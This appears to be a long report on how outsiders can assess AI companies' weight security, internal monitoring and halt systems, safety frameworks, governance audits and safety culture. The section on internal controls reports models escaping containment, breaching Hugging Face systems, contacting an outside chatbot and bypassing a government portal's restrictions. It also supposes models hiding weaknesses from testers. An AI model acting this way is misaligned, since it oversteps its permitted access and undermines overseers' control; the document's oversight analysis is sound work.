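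Large model weights are easier to defend because they take longer to steal. At a gigabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. Testers should therefore check whether the limit covers every route out, including cloud backups and staff devices. As with other red-teaming, if penetration testers fail to reach their goal, how reassuring that is depends on their skill and the time they had.

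Several leading AI companies already commission SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they operated over a period, often six months or a year, so it is much stronger evidence. However, the company decides which systems the report covers, so a report on the product that stores customers' data may not mention the research cluster that holds the newest model weights.

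ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains why it has left out any that the standard lists. An outside body then certifies the company's security management system, usually for three years with yearly checks. The certificate shows that the company manages security systematically. Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies how strong an attacker the company must withstand.

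RAND, an American research organisation, addressed that question for AI in 2024 by proposing five security levels, each tied to a kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

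The levels let an assessor connect security to a threat model. If the main worry is a government that would spend heavily to get the weights, a clean SOC 2 report is weak evidence that the company has reached level 4 or 5. Testing those levels directly is difficult, since few penetration testers can match a major intelligence service. Assessors have to rely more on reviewing the design, for example by checking how many people can read the weights and whether any one of them could copy the files alone.

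### Controls inside the company

Most of these defences guard against threats from outside the company, but in 2026 several AI systems caused trouble from inside the companies building them. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

In August OpenAI published new rules for its research systems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors that need little computing power check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause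 the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

The company had also paused some training for two weeks that summer. Another incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

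Detection was well within OpenAI's target. The response was much slower than the August rule allowed, if staff treated this as a likely breach of a critical boundary. An auditor reading the rules in August would have found a sensible deadline for staff to pause the activity, which again shows the difference between how a control is designed and how it operates.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and decided not to resume training the model involved. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

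*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the controls now in place. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of its details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Frontier training has no internet connection. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI tests this containment continuously by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

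Those tests are realistic in that the attackers resemble the systems OpenAI needs to contain. But the next model may be better at escaping than the ones that tested the barriers, and a badly misaligned model might not report every weakness it found. OpenAI could check for both problems by planting a known weakness and seeing whether the models find and report it.

OpenAI now uses a central system to stop jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company attributes the delay to stored permission checks and is trying to reduce it to zero.

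The 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to act. With September's detection times and an immediate decision, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. That is much better, but many agents can do a lot in 19 minutes. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. At that scale, 35 seconds equals nearly 100 hours of work by one agent, and 19 minutes equals more than 3,000 hours.

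An assessor could test the halt with unannounced drills, some at night or at weekends, timing each from the first forbidden action to the last output. At least one drill should take place while the central system is down. The assessor should also compare the list of jobs the central system controls with records of which processors are busy, because a job missing from the list may be impossible to stop centrally.

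Internal deployment needs different controls, since a model can't do ordinary office work while isolated from other systems. When OpenAI's staff use a model for real tasks, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of real coding work. It then applies the public product's classifiers against biological and cyber misuse, and monitors all use of its frontier models, especially for models sending confidential data to places they shouldn't.

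OpenAI has also used replays to test the monitoring itself. After pausing internal access to its long-running model, the company recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It did not give a catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat the original misbehaviour in the replays. A test built from past incidents also can't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

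Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, though outside researchers have begun to examine how AI companies monitor their own agents. OpenAI's disclosure policy makes some checking possible. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An assessor with access could compare the published incidents with the internal log and read the reasons for leaving any out. The assessor could also measure how long the company takes to tell the people affected. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and that the authorities did not hear about it until September.

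## Assessing how a company governs risk

Managers decide how long staff may wait before pausing a suspicious training run and when to tell people affected by an incident. An assessor can study how a company makes such decisions by reading its published policies, checking whether it follows them, or examining its internal records. Outsiders have mostly read the policies, because they need no permission to do so.

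### Scoring published policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so they expected low scores.

For each criterion, the researchers looked for particular elements in the text and chose one of seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 25% if it covers the criterion partly and with few details, and 75% if it covers it thoroughly apart from minor gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may". One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and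 oversees the policy. The researchers couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make risky decisions or to challenge other people's.

The marks feed into weighted averages. The criterion about the risk officer is one of six on advice and challenge, which together make up a fifth of the score for risk governance:

| Part of risk governance | Weight | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% |
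| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% |
| Internal and external audit | 20% | 50% |
| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 50% |
| Culture | 10% | 63% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% |
| Weighted average | | 49% |

Risk governance in turn counts for a quarter of the total, the same as identifying, analysing and treating risks. Anthropic scored 26%, 21% and 41% on those three, and its overall score of 34% was the highest. OpenAI came second with 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. Because of the repeated averaging, a single criterion has little influence, and having no risk officer lowers a company's total by less than one percentage point.

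The detailed marks are more useful than the totals. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The companies did much worse on arrangements for checking those decisions. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only G42, an Emirati company, had a proper management-level risk committee. Nine scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. None scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard that its safeguards must meet, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

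A company that copied its rivals' highest-scoring wording on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%. SaferAI suggests that this gap is the largest because banks and airlines developed the methods long ago and AI companies haven't adopted them. On risk analysis, the same company would score only 39%, and good methods may not exist yet.

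SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can check whether G42's marks were too generous.

### Why two rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from benchmark results to lobbying. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

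Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and as a C+ in its text, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the letter grades.

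Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk governance | Index, safety frameworks | Index, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

SaferAI ranks Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index ranks Meta behind. SaferAI explains that it scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks, and that Meta's was more explicit about threat scenarios while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other rankings also give credit for research and model documentation.

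That explains the overall grades, but it doesn't fully explain why the institute's reviewers also preferred Google DeepMind in the safety frameworks domain, where the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its security to RAND's levels and criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks. Both companies had also updated their frameworks. Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings also depended on the weighting. If the treatment of risks counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%.

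SaferAI and the index disagree more sharply about governance at xAI. SaferAI gave the company credit for written promises and placed it above Google DeepMind and Meta. The index's grade, which is based instead on a company's legal structure and how it handles whistleblowing, was an F for xAI.

Fixed weights make SaferAI's marks easier to reproduce and compare from year to year. Experts who use their own judgment can notice when a framework satisfies a checklist but makes little sense. However, the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers thought the company was mediocre or that they disagreed completely.

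Neither assessment can show how a company behaves when a deadline is close. SaferAI scores whether a process exists, not whether the process is any good, so a framework can earn good marks even if it sets a threshold far too high or provides for an incompetent auditor. A company with careful habits but a vague document will score badly. The index draws on wider evidence but has the same basic problem, because the Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

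### Checking conduct against promises

Checking whether a company kept its commitments is harder than scoring the commitments themselves. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in areas such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

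Those zeros mean that 11 companies had published nothing to show that they protected their weights, not that the weights were unprotected. Companies have good reasons to say little about security, so an outsider's score can't distinguish a broken promise from one kept privately.

A promise to publish something is much easier to check. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. SaferAI found that 12 had done so and named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

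Publishing a framework is easier than following it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where companies usually share them. An early draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. An assessor who read only the final version would find no threshold that Grok 4 had exceeded. xAI can fairly reply that a draft isn't a promise, but any assessor would want an explanation for this sequence of events.

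To count fairly, an assessor should start by breaking each policy into single promises and recording each one's exact wording, its date and the evidence that would show whether the company kept it. The company will have kept some promises, broken some and changed others. Many will be impossible to check from outside, and it is misleading to count those as kept or broken.

SaferAI found that two companies had weakened their frameworks during the study. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also removed a benchmark ("e.g. 2x") for how much a model would have to speed up AI research to count as dangerous. Neither company explained the changes, so outsiders could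 not tell whether there were good reasons for them or whether practice inside the companies had changed.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic explained why it dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers had taken this commitment to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed it. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding measures are now in the second group.

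Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Anthropic judges whether either situation has arisen, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Neither seems likely while several companies have similarly capable models and some disclose very little.

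The company's main reason is that risk depends on every developer. If only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace of development. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the security described in the old policy may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

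Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, mention another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competition was already foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. One of the institute's reviewers said that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta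 have also loosened their own pause pledges.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. They also think that a real pause would have sent governments a powerful signal, and that a report disclosing high risk won't. On balance, they still think it was better to change the promise honestly than to leave it in place when Anthropic would probably have broken it.

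An assessor can avoid settling that argument by judging a company's conduct against the version of its policy in force at the time, and recording any promise later removed as withdrawn. To call Anthropic's promise broken, an assessor would need evidence that the company passed a threshold without the safeguards its policy then required. It would also be too generous to call the promise kept, because it was meant for a situation that Anthropic says had not yet arisen. If so, the company withdrew the promise without ever having to show whether it would keep it when that required a sacrifice.

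It also matters how close the old promise was to taking effect. Version 3.0 removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It also removed the duty to make a case, once a model reached that threshold, that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The change looks very different if the company's own tests showed in February that a model was about to reach the threshold than if that was still years away. An assessor with inside access would ask for those test results, the drafts of the new policy and the record of the board's discussion, while outsiders can only compare dates.

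The replacement promises also need testing. Anthropic undertook to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to describe in each one where its practice had departed from the last. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on schedule, but a company can easily leave out a departure without anyone noticing, so it counts in Anthropic's favour that its August report disclosed the missing filters on its contractor platforms. Other parts of the policy are much harder to check. Anthropic plans to publish goals and grade its own progress, and it must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a model above the very high capability bar and the public version omits important information.

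Anthropic lists three further versions issued between 2 April and 26 May 2026, each with a helpful marked-up comparison. Anyone who assesses the company against "the policy" still has to say which of the four versions from February to May they mean.

### The three lines model

Published policy and visible conduct leave out most of what happens between a worrying test result and a release. Banks and other large organisations divide responsibility for managing risk under what they call the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product. They own the risks, meaning that dealing with them is part of their job. The second line is specialists who set the rules, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that the managers it examines can't suppress its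 findings.

At an AI company, the first line would include the teams that train models and run products. A safety committee or risk officer would normally belong to the second, although in practice the two overlap. Safety researchers, for example, often build a safeguard, test it and advise on whether it is good enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, oversees the policy that governs them and receives reports of violations, so SaferAI had trouble assigning the role to a line. This arrangement may work well with a conscientious officer, but the third line still has to check the officer's own decisions.

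*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what a third line would look like. It proposes that auditors start from a list of the company's worst risks. For each risk, they would trace how harm could occur, step by step, and mark the points where a control should stop it. If the risk is a large cyberattack by a customer, those points include the capability tests, the classifier, the monitoring of accounts, the incident team and the release decision. The auditors would then rank these points by the risk that remains, and the board would approve an audit plan for the year.

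Auditors can't assess only the easiest of these points. An audit of decision-making is inexpensive and its results stay valid the longest, but a well-run committee may still be relying on a classifier that doesn't work.

Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Employees know the systems and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. A fully external team looks more independent but has to learn everything from scratch. Hiring auditors from the safety team solves the shortage of expertise, though they may end up auditing controls they designed, a problem usually handled with a cooling-off period.

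High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. They suggest annual audits for things that change slowly, such as the powers of committees, and automated checks for logs and access rights. After an incident, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Auditing everything more often would take time from the safety staff whose work the audit is supposed to protect.

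### Tracing one release

The most direct way to audit a release process is to pick a release and follow it through the records. Suppose that an imaginary company launches a coding model on Friday 13 March. Its framework requires a test of hacking ability, working account monitoring, advice from a safety committee and the chief executive's approval. The auditor asks for five records:

| Record | What the auditor finds |
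|---|---|
| Test results, 3 March | The model is below the company's threshold for hacking ability. |
| Dissent, 10 March | An evaluator tells the safety committee that the team had four days for a ten-day test, and asks for a delay. |
| Exception, 11 March | The head of product allows the launch to go ahead without account monitoring for 30 days. |
| Sign-off, 12 March | The chief executive approves the launch on the basis of a two-page summary from the committee. |
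| Board minutes, 17 March | The directors note that the launch has taken place. |

The file has a document with a date and a name on it for every required step, so a reviewer with a checklist would pass it. But the auditor has to look at how the documents fit together.

Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the cryptographic hash of the model that evaluators tested with the hash of the model that customers received. In this case, the two hashes differ. According to the training logs, engineers trained the model further on coding on 8 March, and nobody repeated the test. The 3 March result is accurate, but only for an earlier version that the company never released.

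The committee's summary gave the test result but left out the evaluator's objection. The auditor would interview the evaluator and the summary's author to find out who heard the objection and why it was omitted. Perhaps the two had discussed it and the evaluator was satisfied, in which case the only fault is that nobody wrote this down. Or perhaps the author left it out because they thought the chief executive didn't want to hear about delays.

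The exception looks like the worst problem. The head of product had a launch target to meet, so someone else should have decided whether to waive a safety requirement. The exception was supposed to last until 12 April, but system logs show that account monitoring began on 4 May. The product therefore ran for 22 days without a required control or permission to omit it. An auditor who found this would check every other exception from the past year to see how many had also continued past their expiry dates.

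Nothing in the case shows that the launch caused any harm, and the model may have been safe. But the chief executive approved the launch without knowing whether the model was safe, and believed the evidence was much better than it was.

### Who could have stopped it

In effect, only two people could have stopped the release, and both wanted it to go ahead. The head of product could have refused the exception, and the chief executive could have refused to sign. The evaluator could object but could not delay anything, and the committee could only advise. The directors had authority over all of them but heard about the launch four days later. An internal auditor wouldn't have stopped it either, because auditors report on decisions rather than make them.

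Companies differ in who makes the final decisions about risk. At OpenAI, leadership can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, but a board committee can review them and the board can reverse them. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and what to do about releases. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models also being risky.

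It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes. The institute's reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. A board can usually overrule managers whatever a safety framework says, but it can do so in time only if someone tells the directors before the launch.

Formal power is also weak evidence unless somebody has used it. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors look for decisions that the framework stopped or substantially changed. The OpenAI committee's two requests for delay, which came out in court, are evidence of this kind. A company that has released a dozen models and never delayed or altered one for safety reasons may have been careful enough not to need to. An auditor could test that explanation by looking at the closest calls, and could ask each person with the power to stop a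 release how they would stop the next one. If they give different answers, or name each other, that power probably doesn't work in practice.

### Does this reward paperwork?

A sceptic could say that managers who expect an audit will write fuller minutes and collect more signatures, but may be no more willing to delay a launch. Audits could even make risk management worse. Staff who know that an auditor, or later a court, will read their objections may raise them in person rather than in writing, and the paperwork could take up time that people would otherwise spend testing models.

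In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it failed to fix known flaws in its software, and hackers used those flaws to break in. Gomez and colleagues themselves cite the case as a warning about audits that look only at governance.

They answer that a competent auditor goes beyond the documents and uses interviews, incident records and system logs to find out whether a control works in practice. In the imaginary release, the hash and the monitoring logs revealed what had happened. Nobody had created either to impress an auditor, and both would have been hard to fake. Boeing, too, had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits of its factories showed that workers weren't following them.

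This seems right, but it depends on the access the auditor gets. If a company shares its policies and minutes but doesn't give access to its logs or staff, it can do well in the audit on good paperwork alone, because the auditor can't see anything else. Professional standards let auditors state in such cases that they can give only "limited assurance". It also depends on what the company asks the auditor to review. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a risk report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

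## Measuring safety culture

In the imaginary release, an evaluator objected in writing. If the file had contained no objection, the auditor would have had to work out whether staff had no concerns or had not voiced them. Most of the available methods come from nuclear engineers and industrial psychologists, who have spent decades on the same problem.

### From Chernobyl to the factory survey

INSAG, a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in the 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. INSAG's report *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), often called INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

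Attitudes can't be observed directly, so INSAG proposed looking for their effects. At a power plant, these include whether staff follow procedures when a quicker way is available, how long safety systems stay out of service, and whether people report mistakes that did no harm. INSAG also looked at how managers treat errors, accepting that gross negligence calls for discipline but warning against punishment that encourages people to hide mistakes.

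INSAG expected organisations to respond to general advice with "But this is what we do already", so it added a list of questions they could use to examine themselves. However, a plant could answer generously to get a good result. Seven years later, the definition of safety culture was well known, but the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar had started with something easier to measure, workers' views of how much safety mattered where they worked. In a 1980 study, he gave a 40-item questionnaire on this to workers at 20 industrial companies. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another. Inspectors tended to judge safety programmes more effective at companies where workers gave higher ratings. Workers' views of managers' attitudes to safety were among the most important parts of the score.

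Zohar called these shared perceptions "safety climate". The term now means what staff perceive, at a given time, about how much safety counts in practice. In their review of the research, Griffin and Curcuruto also treat climate as a collective perception. Climate is the part of safety culture that surveys measure. It can change within days of a dismissal or an accident, while the underlying habits usually change more slowly.

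Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that safety climate differed meaningfully between work groups in the same organisation, and attributed the differences to how supervisors used their discretion. The organisation's overall climate affected safety behaviour only through each group's climate. At an AI company, a chief executive's speech about caution may therefore matter less than how a team leader reacts when someone asks for another week of testing.

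### Turning answers into a finding

To design a survey, assessors first choose the topics, such as pressure to meet deadlines or what happens to people who raise concerns. They write several statements on each, because one badly worded statement can distort the result. Some statements should be negative, to expose people who tick "agree" for every statement. Staff rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The assessors also decide in advance which groups to compare and the smallest group whose results they will report.

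Suppose one statement is "My managers would delay a launch over an unresolved safety concern", and two teams of nine people respond:

| Team | Answers | Average | Variance | Agreement (r_wg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Evaluation | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The last column is an index of agreement within a group:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected by chance)

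If people chose among five answers at random, the variance would be (5² − 1)/12, or 2. The product team's variance is 0.5, so its index is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. An index of 1 means everybody gave the same answer, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually treat a negative index as 0, and many require about 0.7 before they use a group's average to describe the group.

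A company that reported only averages would find no difference between these teams, even though two of the nine evaluators have no confidence at all in their managers. Those two might be the only ones who have ever asked for a delay. If so, the assessor can learn more from their answers than from the other seven evaluators' answers. Publishing the split could expose them, so the sensible next step is to interview the whole team.

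High agreement does not necessarily indicate a good safety culture, since the index would also be 1 if all nine people answered "strongly disagree". A good company-wide average can also hide low scores from the safety team. For example, if 160 product staff average 4.4 and 40 safety staff average 2.0, the company averages 3.9.

The index also depends on the distribution assumed for chance answers. Many people who answer without much thought favour the upper end of a scale. If careless staff gave 5% ones, 15% twos, 20% threes, 35% fours and 25% fives, the chance variance would be 1.34 instead of 2, and the product team's index would fall to 0.63 for the same answers, below the usual cut-off.

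A survey score is mainly useful for deciding what to investigate next. If most staff doubt that managers would delay a launch, assessors can ask when managers last delayed one, who requested the delay and what happened to that person. If records and interviews match the survey answers, assessors can defend the finding.

### Silence and fear

Some employees won't answer the survey. Suppose a company has 200 staff, 120 respond, and 96 of those agree that they can raise concerns safely. The company could truthfully report that 80% of respondents agreed. Across all staff, the figure would be 48% if none of the 80 non-respondents agreed, 60% if 30% of them did, and 88% if they all did.

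Assessors can narrow that range by checking which teams had the lowest response rates and by asking an outsider to interview some of the people who didn't respond. They also need to contact people who have recently left, because otherwise a company's score could improve when its critics leave.

Fear also affects the people who do answer. A questionnaire that asks for team, seniority and start date can identify someone in a group of eight, even without a name. An outside organisation should therefore run the survey and keep the individual answers to itself, and staff must believe that it will.

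A technique called randomised response gives respondents more protection. Each person privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern this year?" Those who get heads answer yes regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 62% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 12 come from the half who answered honestly, which suggests that about 24% of staff kept quiet. A manager who saw one person's yes would not know whether it was due to the coin. However, with 200 respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the method is little use for a single team.

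### Interviews, meetings and records

The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* combines surveys with interviews, document review and observation. It covers security rather than accident prevention, but the same combination suits safety culture because few people can keep up a false impression across all four methods.

In interviews, questions about events work better than questions about values. Almost anyone will agree that safety is a priority, but someone asked to describe their last disagreement over a launch date has to name a decision, and the interviewer can check the account against other people's and the records. Interviewees should include junior staff, contractors and people who lost an argument. Two assessors can make the analysis less subjective by sorting the answers into themes separately and comparing their results.

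Focus groups bring together several people of similar rank. If one participant says "we always skip that check before a launch", others may nod, which suggests that the practice is normal. But people may not criticise a popular manager in front of colleagues, so private interviews are better for questions about retaliation.

Assessors can learn more from watching a release meeting than from reading its minutes. They might record who speaks, whether anyone asks how the test results could be wrong, and whether the chair responds to a junior employee's doubt by asking a question, changing the plan or moving on. People behave better in front of an observer, so assessors should attend several meetings.

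A company's documents show what it rewards. INSAG advised plants not to base incentives on output alone. At an AI company, assessors could check whether bonuses depend on launch dates, and whether anyone who delayed a launch has since been promoted.

Some assessors summarise all this evidence on a maturity scale. The sociologist Ron Westrum called organisations pathological, bureaucratic or generative according to how they handle information. Safety researchers working with the oil industry later developed a five-level version:

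| Level | What typically happens when someone raises a concern |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers ignore or punish the person. |
| Reactive | Managers act if an accident has already happened. |
| Calculative | Staff fill in the right form and follow the procedure. |
| Proactive | Managers look for similar problems elsewhere. |
| Generative | Managers have already been asking for bad news, and staff expect to give it. |

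The labels are easy to understand, but a company rarely fits just one level. Its security team might be proactive while its product team is reactive. Managers may also rate the company higher than their staff do. The size of that gap is often more useful to know than the level itself, because managers who think they already hear all the bad news have little reason to look for it.

### Regulators that assess culture

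Regulators in other industries can insist on this kind of access. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later added safety culture to its routine oversight. Inspectors consider whether cultural problems contributed to the faults they find. If a plant's performance gets bad enough, the regulator expects the owner to commission an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture and sends its own team to interview staff.

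The Dutch central bank began supervising behaviour and culture at banks in about 2011. Its specialists, who include psychologists, study documents, survey staff, interview directors and sit in on board meetings. In 2018, an inquiry set up by Australia's banking regulator concluded that financial success had made Commonwealth Bank complacent. The regulator then required the bank to hold another A$1 billion in capital until it had dealt with the findings.

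Culture is hard to measure precisely, but these regulators act on what they find. They use several kinds of evidence and can return to check for changes. Their legal powers matter at least as much as their questionnaires, because a bank can't end the inquiry by declining an interview.

### Does safety climate predict accidents?

*Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* argues that a climate factor measured in a survey should count as key only if it predicts an organisation's safety performance. Psychologists have mostly tested such predictions against workplace injuries, and several have combined the results in meta-analyses.

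| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006) | Safety climate and accidents | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues (2009) | One person's view of the climate and accidents | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues (2009) | A group's shared climate and accidents | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | Climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | Injuries and later climate | −0.29 |

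The correlations are negative because a better climate goes with fewer accidents. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. This is about 6% for Beus and colleagues' −0.24, and even −0.39 leaves 85% of the variation in accidents unexplained. An assessor can therefore learn something about risk from climate scores, but can't reliably predict from them which workplaces will have accidents.

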